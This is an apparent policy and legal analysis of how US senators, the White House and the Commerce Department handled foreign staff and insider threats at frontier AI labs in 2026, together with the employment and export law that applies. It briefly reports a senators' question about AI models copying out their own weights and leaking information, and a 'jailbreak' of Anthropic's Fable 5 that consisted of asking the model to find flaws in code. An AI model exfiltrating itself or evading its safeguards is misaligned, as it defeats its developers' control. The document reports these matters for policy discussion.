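On 29 April, Senators Grassley and Banks sent the same letter to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and two young labs, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines. Banks's office published the full text in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026). The senators asked each company how it vets and monitors people in privileged roles, how many people can access model weights or closely related material, and how that number has changed. They also asked how many Chinese nationals had such access and whether the company considered any role too sensitive for a Chinese national to hold.

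In one of the nine questions, the two Republican senators asked whether a company would tell the government if one of its AI models tried to copy out its own weights or pass sensitive information to China. AI safety advocates have worried for years about models that act against their developers, and the senators raised that danger alongside human spying.

The senators asked for a count of Chinese citizens, but the evidence they gave was about ethnicity and ties to mainland China, which such a count doesn't measure. They cited an April 2025 report claiming that China's Ministry of State Security targets *ethnic* Chinese as a matter of policy, and that people with family or money in mainland China are especially easy to pressure.

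The questions about access are better. If a lab replied that 40 people could copy its weights and that six of them were Chinese citizens, the senators would know that the problem for the lab's most valuable asset involved six people, far fewer than its whole Chinese staff.

The letter asked for replies by 26 May, though Axios gave the deadline as 20 May. The senators did not promise to publish the replies. The closest thing to a public answer came from Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI, at the April event where she asked for a faster path to citizenship. Infobae's *El arresto de un ingeniero de OpenAI reavivó temores sobre la contratación* (2026) reports her estimates that a significant number of OpenAI's employees were not US citizens, some of them Chinese, and that only half of the world's 300 leading AI researchers were American. "Significant" is too vague to show whether she meant a tenth of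 the staff or half of it.

### What the White House offered in early June

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It created a voluntary scheme in which developers can show the government a frontier model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access, according to S&P Global (2026).

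The order would have gone much further if it had included a bar on foreign employees, which officials reportedly suggested. The only source for that suggestion is a press report by The Information, so it is unclear which officials wanted the bar, how seriously the White House considered it, or whether it would have covered green-card holders.

A few days later, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies to secure the most advanced models. It listed "assisting with personnel vetting" among the kinds of help. This could be valuable because the FBI might already know whether a foreign intelligence service has contacted a job applicant, which a lab has no way of finding out. In Just Security's version, the government would keep the sensitive information and send the lab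 only a recommendation about access.

The memorandum only offers help, and companies can decline it. Still, the administration's written policy at the start of June was to help labs check their staff, and a week later the Commerce Department took a very different approach.

### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 was widely available, while Mythos 5 went mostly to organisations that had passed vetting, according to DW. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any country or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, until further notice. The wording, quoted in a Bloomberg report reposted by News Times (2026), expressly included deemed exports, so the requirement also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees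 in San Francisco. The letter also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence. He did not explain the danger. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had told it about a "jailbreak", a way to get around Fable's safeguards. According to the company, the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration had found a few minor weaknesses that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

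Administration officials said Amazon had raised the jailbreak and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Press reports said the government feared that people could use the jailbreak to find unknown software flaws and write working attack code.

The jailbreak would work as well for an American as for a foreigner, regardless of who was right about it. Commerce restricted foreign persons because the tool it had was export controls, which are aimed at foreigners and foreign countries.

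Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for every customer, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It did not have this problem with its own staff, whose immigration status it already knew. Anthropic said in its statement that the directive covered its foreign employees, but did not say whether American staff could keep using the models internally.

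### What it meant for Anthropic's staff

Press reports described the people affected as foreign nationals or, in Fortune (2026), "non-citizen employees". The letter used the narrower term "foreign person", which excludes green-card holders, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. Green-card holders therefore needed no licence, although the headlines implied they did.

The number of employees who lost access is not public. The earlier middle estimate for a rule of this scope was about 165 people in a lab of 1,000 researchers.

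The cut-off applied regardless of how long people had worked at Anthropic, what they worked on or whether anyone had vetted them. It treated Canadian and Chinese citizens on visas the same way. If any engineers working on Fable's safeguards were foreign persons, they could not run the model without a licence, even to fix the weakness that worried the government.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter dropping the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. On 30 June Commerce lifted the remaining controls, including those on Fable 5, and Anthropic began restoring access.

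| Dates in June 2026 | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Anthropic's foreign-person staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Mostly vetted organisations | General public | No licence needed |
| 12–26 June | Disabled for all customers | Disabled for all customers | Licence needed for both models |
| 26–30 June | Returning to approved organisations | Disabled for all customers | Licence needed for Fable 5 only |
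| From 30 June | Controls lifted | Controls lifted | No licence needed |

For four days, Anthropic's foreign staff could legally use the model the company had kept from the public but not the one it had offered to everyone.

The passage of the second letter that Axios quoted makes no exception for Chinese citizens on Anthropic's staff. Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place, but he did not describe the safeguards. Anthropic may have agreed privately to new checks on its employees, but judging by what is public, Commerce cut off every foreign person at the company and later let them all back in, without examining anyone individually either time. Anyone who thinks Chinese staff are a serious danger should find the decision to let them back in as careless as the cut-off.

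### The letter's legal footing

Lutnick relied partly on a rule about exports that could help foreign military intelligence. The rule concerns a set of countries that includes China and Russia, but the letter applied equally to Britons and Canadians. Mayer Brown, a law firm, said that a worldwide licence requirement for every foreign person was unprecedented, and that the department's published opinions had for years said remote use of cloud software was not an export. In Congress, supporters of the Remote Access Security Act are trying to give the department power over remote access, which suggests they doubt it already has it.

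On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to strike the letter down. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

The government's legal position is probably stronger for some employees than for customers. A customer sees only Fable 5's answers, not its weights or code, and the Harvard essay calls it a considerable stretch to treat this as a release of technology. An employee who works directly with the weights probably does receive controlled technology, if the weights are controlled at all. Lutnick's letter applied the same rule to that employee, a marketing colleague who used the chatbot, and a customer in Toronto.

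### Congress asks for reasons

On 18 June, while both models were still offline, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions, which Representative Liccardo's office (2026) published. The four members asked whether other public models had the same abilities, what technical tests the decision was based on, and whether Commerce planned to send similar letters to other developers. They did not ask about Anthropic's foreign employees.

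Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House hearing in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, though the State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications. Asked whether the letter had begun with a call from Amazon's chief executive, he replied, "It wasn't based on a phone call". Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, doubted that the government could compel the next lab to come forward under a voluntary scheme. Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

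If Kessler meant this as a warning, showing new models to the government is less voluntary than the executive order implies, because a lab that declines risks some of its own researchers losing access to them. Just Security's contributors reach a similar conclusion because the June settlement covered only two models and Commerce could do the same to any lab.

In a letter to six senior officials on 3 August, released by Senator Schiff's office (2026), Democratic senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly asked what legal powers the administration would use against foreign nationals inside the United States. They also asked how it would avoid cutting off "foreign-national employees who are determined not to present a national security risk". They did not suggest who should make that determination, but the phrase implies that someone looks at each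 person, which is close to the case-by-case position on the national laboratories.

The five senators accepted that the government might have had a real security concern in June. They objected mainly to how unpredictably it had acted, which they thought would drive customers and allies towards Chinese models. As evidence, they mentioned that the share price of a Chinese lab on an American trade blacklist roughly doubled after the cut-off. This is weak evidence, because investors in Chinese AI had many other reasons to buy in the summer of 2026. The senators asked for an answer within 30 days and a law that would publicly set out the process.

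### Making Pentagon suppliers report their vetting

On 29 September Gillibrand joined Banks, one of the two senators behind the April letters, in introducing S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. The bill would apply to companies that have, or want, Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), the company must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous three years, or use a model from a developer that has.

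These suppliers would have to report how they vet staff, limit access, guard against insider threats and protect model weights. They would submit this information with every bid and certify it again at least every 90 days. They would also report known or suspected espionage, theft and sabotage, and would have 72 hours to tell the Pentagon about anything that posed an acute risk to national security. The Pentagon would have to inform the armed services committees of Congress within seven days.

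According to The Vanguard USA's summary of the text, none of these duties depends on anyone's nationality. The summary also mentions no minimum standard of vetting. A supplier that ran only basic background checks could apparently comply by saying so, although Pentagon buyers might then prefer a competitor.

The two sponsors want the information for different reasons. Banks has linked the reporting rule to Chinese nationals in American AI labs, according to Fox. Gillibrand told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon was moving towards deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails in place". Her earlier bill, from June, would have given contractors three days to report security breaches and seven to report worrying behaviour by a model, according to Defense One (2026). A reporting rule serves both purposes, but a rule about whom labs may hire would probably have divided the sponsors.

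S. 5601 would not cover every frontier lab directly. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, but left out Anthropic because of a dispute over military use of its models. If Anthropic remains excluded, it might have no reporting duty of its own, even though its foreign staff lost access in June and even if other contractors built on its models.

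Other proposals are only advisory. In June Representative Ronny Jackson, a Texas Republican, offered an amendment to the annual defence bill that would have the Pentagon write guidance for AI contractors on vetting, monitoring and access. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee, 2026) would base the recommended scrutiny on how sensitive a person's access is, and contractors would not have to follow the guidance. A Senate bill described by MeriTalk would have the National Security Agency recommend vetting and other defences against insider threats.

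Congress has treated the AI companies more leniently than the national laboratories, even though a frontier lab's model weights may be worth more to Beijing than much of what the national laboratories publish. One reason is that the government owns the national laboratories and can decide who enters them. The companies also have more to lose from a ban, and they lobby Congress about it.

### After the arrest and the midterms

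The arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, the Saudi engineer whom prosecutors accuse of bugging an OpenAI conference room, led to calls for labs to hire Americans, the loudest of them from outside government. Palmer Luckey, who runs the weapons maker Anduril, and the investor Shaun Maguire argued on X that the industry should concentrate on hiring US citizens. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said in the same Infobae article that AI had become too powerful for countries other than the United States and China to ignore, and that theft was the fastest and cheapest way to catch up.

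Some Trump administration officials see the employment of Chinese nationals at AI companies as a vulnerability, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. But the arrest of a Saudi permanent resident did not obviously help their case, and it does not appear to have led to a new bill or congressional letter about foreign staff. Twenty House Democrats did write to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in late October, but they asked him to protect whistleblowers and to keep the company's pause on its most capable models until independent oversight existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

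The White House's response was also general. Jay Clayton, who chairs its new Super Intelligence Force, told CNBC after the group's first meeting that commercial and state-sponsored espionage were both "realities". He cited the OpenAI case but did not call it state-sponsored. The force set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and the president's science advisers will study the risks of advanced AI. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* mentions no plan for hiring or vetting.

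S. 5601 would have made little difference in the Alfozan case. It would probably have covered OpenAI, which would then have had to tell the Pentagon about a suspected recorder in a room where executives discussed government work. But OpenAI staff found the device themselves and the FBI made an arrest, so the bill's main effect would have been to inform one more agency.

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the November elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Cotton, Lee and Grassley will lose their committee chairs when the new Congress meets in January. Since Democrats were already holding up the GATE Act in committee, a statutory ban at the national laboratories now looks unlikely. But the eleven senators had asked the Energy Secretary to impose the ban as department policy, which he can do without a vote in Congress.

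The reporting rule has a better chance of passing because one of its sponsors is a Democrat. Bills that have not passed expire with the old Congress in early January, so for now the rule depends on the annual defence bill. On 1 December lawmakers were still negotiating that bill, focusing mostly on exports of AI chips to China.

The oversight that Democrats have promised for 2027 also focuses mainly on chips, because of a scandal at Nvidia. The New York Times reported in October that American intelligence officials regarded a former executive at one of the company's large customers as a Chinese intelligence asset, and that she had a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Rules about foreign staff would not have applied to Huang, who is a US citizen. He acknowledged an affair, resigned and returned to his post 11 days later. Nvidia's board opened an investigation into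 reports that a foreign intelligence agency had targeted him.

Other Democratic plans concern how AI companies disclose safety incidents and how federal agencies use AI for surveillance. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI, to expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build new models. The priorities that Lau and colleagues list do not include foreign employees.

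The Commerce Department will keep its power to cut off foreign staff after the election unless a court or the new Congress limits it. Lutnick's letter of 26 June reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the licence requirements if circumstances changed. He lifted them four days later, but neither he nor Kessler has promised that Commerce won't do the same with the next model.

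## What does US law allow employers and the government to do?

Anthropic was obeying an order when it cut off its foreign-person staff after the Commerce Department's June letter. If it had shut out all its Chinese-born staff on its own initiative, it would almost certainly have broken federal employment law. A lab can break the law by being too open or too strict, because export law requires companies to treat some foreign staff differently, while employment law forbids them to treat people differently because of where they come from.

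Suppose four Chinese-born engineers apply for the same job at a frontier lab in San Francisco. One is now an American citizen, one is a Chinese citizen with a green card, one is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, and one is a Canadian citizen on a work visa. The job consists of handling model weights and testing an unreleased model for weapons-related abilities, so refusing someone access to them amounts to refusing them the job.

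### What export law requires

The deemed-export rule is part of the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department administers. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024), a company can release technology to someone in writing, in conversation or by letting them inspect equipment that reveals it. The rule also covers source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, which machines run. The guidelines do not mention model weights, and it is unsettled whether a frontier model's weights count as controlled technology.

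A company needs a licence to share technology with a foreign national only if sending that technology to the person's own country would require one. Published research needs no licence, and neither does "fundamental research", which scientists intend to publish. A lab's secret training methods don't qualify for either exemption, though much of what a lab knows may not be on the control list.

The Bureau of Industry and Security assigns a person to the country of their most recent citizenship or permanent residency. Its *Deemed Export FAQs* give the example of an Indian who becomes a British citizen and keeps his Indian passport; releasing technology to him is an export to the United Kingdom. By the same reasoning, the Canadian engineer counts as Canadian, and the lab needs a licence only for technology it would need a licence to send to Canada. The rule does not apply to the American or the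 green-card holder. Only a release to the Chinese citizen on a visa counts as an export to China.

The bureau can look further when someone's status is uncertain, such as when there are signs of involvement in a foreign missile or nuclear programme. It then weighs the person's family, professional, financial and employment ties to decide which country they are closest to. It might treat an engineer with a Canadian passport as Chinese if he still worked for a Chinese weapons institute.

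A researcher's current employer can matter as much as their nationality. The FAQs describe an Indian on sabbatical from an organisation on the Entity List, the government's trade blacklist. A release to him counts as a release to that organisation, so even otherwise uncontrolled technology needs a licence. The ordinary rules apply to someone who has left a blacklisted employer. A lab would therefore face this extra requirement if it hosted a researcher on leave from a blacklisted Chinese university, but not if it hosted a former employee of the same university.

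Each licence application covers one person, and the bureau returns any that list more. The company must submit the person's passport, visa, work permit and résumé, a detailed account of what the person will do, and its technology control plan (its written rules on who may access controlled technology). The résumé must cover birthplace, every citizenship, education, past jobs, publications and military service, with an explanation for any gap. The bureau uses it to judge whether the person might pass the technology on. The government therefore already vets individual foreign staff at private companies, and applications can cover Chinese citizens.

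The bureau's stated policy is to approve an application if it sees no unacceptable risk of diversion and the company accepts the conditions. It also considers the licensing policy for the particular technology, which can be much stricter for China. A licence lasts only while the engineer's visa and work permit are valid, and the company must report once a year on any change in status. If the engineer gets a green card, the company no longer needs the licence.

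Some licence exceptions let companies share certain technology with nationals of partner countries without applying, but Just Security found no comparable exception for Chinese nationals. While officials consider an application for a Chinese engineer, the lab must keep that engineer away from the controlled work. In the middle estimate used earlier, a lab with 1,000 researchers has about 90 Chinese citizens on visas. If all of them needed controlled technology, the lab would have to file about 90 applications.

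The rules are stricter for weapons. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover technical data about military equipment. Its policy is to deny licences for Chinese nationals, so the lab has little chance of getting one for the Chinese engineer on a visa.

The Canadian also has a problem under the ITAR. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for its researchers, states that a release counts as an export to every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship. The University of Pittsburgh's *Deemed Exports* instead uses country of birth and all current citizenships. If the Canadian was a Chinese citizen before she emigrated, both tests connect her to China, and the denial policy presumably applies. For someone born in Beijing to Canadian parents, only Pittsburgh's test would show a connection to China.

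A lab testing a model's knowledge of weapons can't always tell beforehand whether an answer will contain data covered by the Commerce rules or by the ITAR. It therefore has a legal reason to keep both visa holders out of those tests, but not the American or the green-card holder.

### National origin

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of national origin in hiring, firing and the terms and conditions of a job. It also forbids them to classify staff by national origin in a way that harms their prospects. Taking an engineer off a project because she was born in Wuhan is therefore as unlawful as refusing to hire her for that reason. She would only have to show that her origin was a motivating factor, even if the lab had other reasons too.

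Title VII also covers the checks themselves. According to *Pre-Employment Inquiries and Security/Background Checks for Certain Religious or Ethnic Groups*, guidance from the EEOC, the federal agency that enforces the law, an employer may run the same background checks on members of an ethnic group as on all other applicants, but may not subject only that group to heightened security checks. A lab that reviewed foreign contacts only for its Chinese-born staff would violate this guidance.

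Reviewing everyone who can copy the weights is legally much safer than reviewing only foreign nationals. Staff from China could still complain that questions about relatives abroad affect them more than other staff, and the lab would then have to show that the review is job-related and consistent with business necessity. That should be fairly easy to show for staff who handle the weights and much harder for marketing staff.

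In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973), the Supreme Court held that Title VII does not forbid a company to require US citizenship, as long as it isn't using the requirement to exclude people of a particular national origin. A ban on Chinese citizens alone is harder to defend. The company would still be hiring other foreign nationals, such as Canadians and Indians, so a court would probably treat the ban as national-origin discrimination. The lab could argue that it was responding to China's intelligence law and not to anyone's ancestry, but an employer normally can't treat a whole nationality as a risk because of what some of its members might do.

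Title VII's national-security exception lets an employer reject or dismiss someone who has not met a security requirement for the job, but only if the requirement belongs to a security programme under a federal statute or an executive order. For example, it can apply to a job on a classified contract that requires a clearance. It does not apply to a policy that a lab's own security team wrote. If the White House had put the reported bar on foreign employees into its June executive order, labs might have been able to use the exception. Without such an order, a lab that imposed the same bar would have to defend it as an ordinary employment decision.

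### Citizenship

In 1986, Congress passed an immigration law that partly filled the gap left by *Espinoza*. The U.S. Code's *Unfair immigration-related employment practices* forbids employers to discriminate by citizenship status in hiring, recruiting or firing. It protects US citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most green-card holders, but not people on work visas. Of the four engineers, it covers only the American and the green-card holder.

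The green-card holder can also lose this protection if she does not apply for US citizenship within six months of becoming eligible, which normally happens five years after she gets the card. China does not allow dual nationality, so an engineer who wants to keep her Chinese passport has a strong reason not to apply. After about five and a half years, this law would no longer prevent a lab from refusing to hire her because she is not a citizen. Title VII would still protect her from national-origin discrimination, and the deemed-export rule would still not apply to her.

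The law allows discrimination that a statute, regulation, executive order or government contract requires. If the Pentagon wrote a citizens-only condition into a contract, a lab could lawfully apply it to staff on that contract. An employer may also choose a citizen over a non-citizen when the two are equally qualified. A lab that wanted to focus on hiring US citizens, as Palmer Luckey urged, could use citizenship to break ties, but it could not turn down a better-qualified green-card holder whom the law still protected.

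Export rules do not give companies permission to hire only citizens, though many have assumed they do. The U.S. Department of Justice's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) explains that neither the Commerce rules nor the ITAR contains any hiring requirements. Both limit what a company may show to foreign persons without a licence.

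The Justice Department advises companies to check export status only for jobs that involve controlled technology, and to keep that check separate from the form that proves a new hire may work in the United States. Workers can choose which documents to show for the form, and these often don't reveal citizenship. In a 2023 settlement over its handling of these checks, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 in civil penalties (Pickard, *DOJ Releases Employer Guidance to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination*) and to stop requiring green-card holders to show foreign passports as a condition of employment (National Law Review, *DOJ Issues Guidance Avoiding Immigration-Related Discrimination When Complying*).

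This complicates the count that Senators Grassley and Banks asked for. A lab knows which of its visa holders are Chinese because it sponsors them, but it may not know which of its green-card holders are. Demanding green-card holders' passports would risk repeating GM's mistake. A voluntary survey whose answers managers couldn't see would be safer, though it would give a less reliable count.

Honda Aircraft limited at least 25 job postings to citizens and green-card holders, which excluded refugees and people with asylum. According to Mondaq, it paid $44,626 and accepted two years of monitoring. Covington's *Achieving Compliance in Hiring Under U.S. Export Control and Anti-Discrimination Laws* (2024) reported that the Justice Department was still investigating companies for similar mistakes. These penalties are trivial for a frontier lab, so any deterrence must come mainly from private lawsuits,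 bad publicity and the risk of losing staff.

Favouring foreign workers can also be unlawful. Facebook reached a $14 million settlement with the Justice and Labor departments over its visa and green-card practices, according to Bloomberg Government's *Little-Known Part of Immigration and Nationality Act Packs a Punch*. The government had accused it of reserving jobs for visa holders it was sponsoring for green cards. Labs that sponsor many foreign researchers run the same risk.

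A civil-rights law from 1866, now known as section 1981, may also protect visa holders. It gives everyone in the country the same right to make contracts, including employment contracts. Federal courts disagree about whether it bars private companies from discriminating against non-citizens, so a lab that refused to hire anyone on a visa could face a lawsuit whose outcome is hard to predict.

### California's law on background checks

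Most frontier labs have their headquarters in California, where the *Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act* (California Civil Code) regulates outside companies that investigate people for employers. An employer that wants a report from one of these companies must tell the person in writing which company will investigate their character, reputation and way of life, describe the nature and scope of the investigation, and get written permission (CalChamber's *Obtaining Investigative Consumer Reports*). The person can also ask for a copy of the report.

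Federal law uses the term "investigative consumer report" only for reports that draw on interviews with people such as neighbours and associates. California's definition covers information from any source, according to *Cal-Peculiarities* (2023), a guide by the law firm Seyfarth. A vendor that searched Chinese-language websites for a candidate's second job would therefore probably be producing an investigative consumer report under California law.

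An employer that breaks the rules owes actual damages or $10,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and may have to pay punitive damages and legal fees. Courts have said little about whether one faulty report can count as several violations. If a lab secretly commissioned reports on 2,000 employees and all of them sued, it would owe at least $20 million.

According to findings in a bill before the California Legislature (2019), the act requires employers to make a disclosure and get written permission whenever they seek a report for employment purposes. If a lab used a vendor for the regular rescreening that Thiergart and colleagues propose, it would apparently need new permission each time.

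Tom Lyons, who spent his career at the CIA, co-founded the 2430 Group to help companies resist economic espionage. In *Written Testimony* to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Lyons (2026) argued that California's law in effect prevents companies from checking employees for foreign influence, because "a counterintelligence assessment is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". He asked Congress to override the law for technology companies.

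Giving candidates a copy of the vetting report carries risks. Suppose a vendor finds that a candidate's co-author works for a Chinese intelligence front. Seeing the report may let an honest candidate explain the connection, but it would also show an agent which of his contacts the vendor has identified, so his handlers could avoid the same mistake next time. Informants might also refuse to talk if they expected the candidate to see what they had said.

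But the act doesn't prohibit the checks, and it gives labs more freedom than Lyons suggested. An employer that already suspects someone of wrongdoing doesn't have to give notice, get permission or provide a copy of the report, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. A lab that saw in its logs that an engineer was copying files could hire an investigator without telling him. Labs could also have their own staff ask candidates about foreign jobs and contacts. When an employer does its own checks, the act mainly covers public records such as arrests, lawsuits and tax liens, according to Seyfarth.

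Overriding California's law alone wouldn't give Lyons what he wants. Congress would also have to change the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires an employer to give a candidate a copy of a vendor's report before rejecting him because of it.

The case against preemption is that background checks can contain mistakes. The California legislature passed the act because it wanted investigators to be fair and impartial and to respect privacy. In the earlier screening example, about 100 of the 102 people on the company's list were innocent. A copy of the report may be their only way to learn that a vendor confused them with someone with the same name, or mistook an old university job for a current one. Even applicants for security clearances have more rights than Lyons's proposal would leave lab employees. Under a 1995 executive order, the government normally gives rejected applicants a written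 explanation, as detailed as national security permits, and lets them reply.

Just Security suggests a narrower override, limited to the procedural requirements that hinder vetting and to a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. That seems the better approach. Congress could let a lab withhold informants' names and the methods behind a finding, but still require it to announce the check, get the candidate's permission and describe the problem to them in general terms. Keeping these requirements would hardly hurt the lab, since everyone applying for such a job would already expect a check.

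Lyons called Chinese nationals "often the first victims of this system" and did not ask for a ban on Chinese staff. He proposed that those under pressure from Beijing be able to report it and receive protection. He also wanted to make it a crime to knowingly take money from organisations that the government has designated as fronts for economic espionage, partly to give companies grounds to dismiss people who take it. Most American employers can already dismiss someone for hiding a second salary, as long as they would treat any other employee the same way.

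### What the Constitution lets the government do

The Constitution restrains the government, not private companies, so it matters for the Energy Department's laboratories, security clearances and the Commerce Department's letters. The Fifth Amendment guarantees due process to every "person", which includes foreign nationals in the United States. Courts also read it to require equal treatment, but how closely they examine a rule depends on whom it singles out.

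Courts would almost certainly strike down a federal rule against Americans of Chinese birth or ancestry. They require a compelling reason for treating citizens differently by ancestry, and in *Schneider v. Rusk* (1964) the Supreme Court struck down a law that disadvantaged naturalised citizens.

Chinese citizens have much less legal protection. In *Mathews v. Diaz* (1976), the Supreme Court let Congress treat some non-citizens worse than others because immigration and foreign relations are matters for the elected branches. On the same day, in *Hampton v. Mow Sun Wong*, it struck down a Civil Service Commission rule that barred most non-citizens from the federal civil service. The court reasoned that a personnel agency could not rely on foreign-policy reasons that belonged to the president or Congress. President Ford then reimposed the ban by executive order, and lower courts upheld it.

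These two cases suggest that a ban on Chinese citizens at the national laboratories would probably survive a court challenge if Congress passed it, as the GATE Act's supporters want. A ban by the Energy Secretary alone would be somewhat more vulnerable in court, although he is responsible for the laboratories' security, whereas the Civil Service Commission was not responsible for foreign policy.

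Security clearance decisions are the hardest government decisions to challenge. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court left them to the executive branch, and courts have generally refused to second-guess them since. In Rattigan's discrimination case, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that *Egan* protects the security office's own deliberations but not colleagues outside that office who report someone in order to trigger an investigation (*Court Review of Information Disclosure*). The court later narrowed this exception to reports that the colleagues knew were false. An engineer from Wuhan might therefore have a case if a rival at work reported a made-up story about her, but probably not if an official refused her a clearance because her parents live in China.

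Export controls are almost as hard to challenge in court. Congress has exempted most of the Commerce Department's export decisions from the usual procedure for suing agencies. A foreign employee who lost access because of another letter like Lutnick's could still argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but would have little chance of winning by arguing only that the decision was unreasonable.

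Companies are most exposed legally when government pressure is informal. If an official telephoned a lab and asked it to move its Chinese staff off a project, the lab could not cite a statute, regulation, executive order or contract that required it. The lab would be responsible for the discrimination, and the staff could sue. A lab that receives such a request should ask for it in writing. An "is informed" letter like Lutnick's probably counts as a legal requirement, because the department sends it under its regulations, but Anthropic's staff never tested this in court.

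### The four engineers compared

The table applies these rules to the lab's possible reasons for refusing each engineer the job.

| Reason for refusal | American from Wuhan | Chinese citizen, green card | Chinese citizen, work visa | Canadian born in China, work visa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy against people born in China | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Company policy against Chinese citizens | Not affected | Almost certainly unlawful | Probably unlawful | Not affected |
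| Company policy of hiring only US citizens | Not affected | Unlawful, unless she missed the deadline to apply for citizenship; then unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Job needs Commerce-controlled technology and the lab has no licence | Unlawful | Unlawful | Lawful to refuse access | Lawful only if Canada needs a licence |
| Job needs ITAR data and the lab has no authorisation | Unlawful | Unlawful | Lawful to refuse access | Lawful to refuse access |
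| A federal programme requires a clearance for the job | Lawful if she can't get one | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| She hid a second employer, and the lab rejects everyone who does | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |

The hardest case is a lab that could apply for an export licence but chooses not to. The export rules do not require a company to apply, and the law against citizenship discrimination does not protect visa holders, so a lab could probably decline to file for anyone. But if it filed for British and Indian engineers and never for Chinese ones, a Chinese engineer would have a plausible claim of national-origin discrimination. The lab could reply that applications for Chinese nationals take more work and are more likely to fail. That defence would be strong for ITAR data, where denial is official policy, and weaker for Commerce-controlled technology, where the bureau judges each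 person individually.

The lab also has to be sure that export rules cover the technology. If it keeps the Chinese engineer away from weights that no export rule covers, it can't use export law to justify the refusal, and it is enforcing its own policy against Chinese citizens. Until Commerce states whether frontier weights need a licence, a lab can't be certain which row of the table applies to it.

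## How do labs check staff now, and how would graded vetting work?

American employment law pushes labs to check everyone who does the same sensitive job, rather than choose whom to check by where they come from. Graded vetting fits that law because scrutiny rises with the harm a person's access could do. Outsiders can't tell how close frontier labs already are to graded vetting, because most of what they know comes from press reports that rely on unnamed people, and the companies have confirmed only some of it.

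### What the press has reported

In March 2024, when prosecutors charged Linwei Ding with stealing Google's secrets, Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) reported that Google and Microsoft had invested in counter-espionage for years, while newer AI companies often had not. John Carlin, a lawyer and former Justice Department official, said of some smaller companies he had advised that "they just haven't thought about it at all". By July, leading technology companies, including OpenAI, had reportedly tightened security checks on staff and job applicants, according to Voice of America's *Silicon Valley steps up screening on Chinese employees to counter espionage*. Only the headline specifically mentions Chinese employees. A company that applied the extra checks only to them would have risked breaking the law on national-origin discrimination.

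OpenAI then limited what its own staff could see. Wilkins's *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* relays a mid-2025 Financial Times report that the company was letting fewer people work on sensitive projects, such as new algorithms, and restricting where they could discuss them, a practice it called "information tenting". It had also installed fingerprint readers in its offices and required approval before its computers could connect to the outside internet.

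OpenAI trains staff to expect approaches from spies. In one scenario, a stranger with a child at a San Francisco playground asks an OpenAI parent about work. People familiar with the sessions told reporters in October 2026 that OpenAI also tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office, to wipe whiteboards in case cleaners are compromised, and to be wary of agents who offer romance. Employees at Anthropic and Google have heard similar warnings, according to Mint. This training treats staff as possible targets rather than suspects, and it requires no information about their families.

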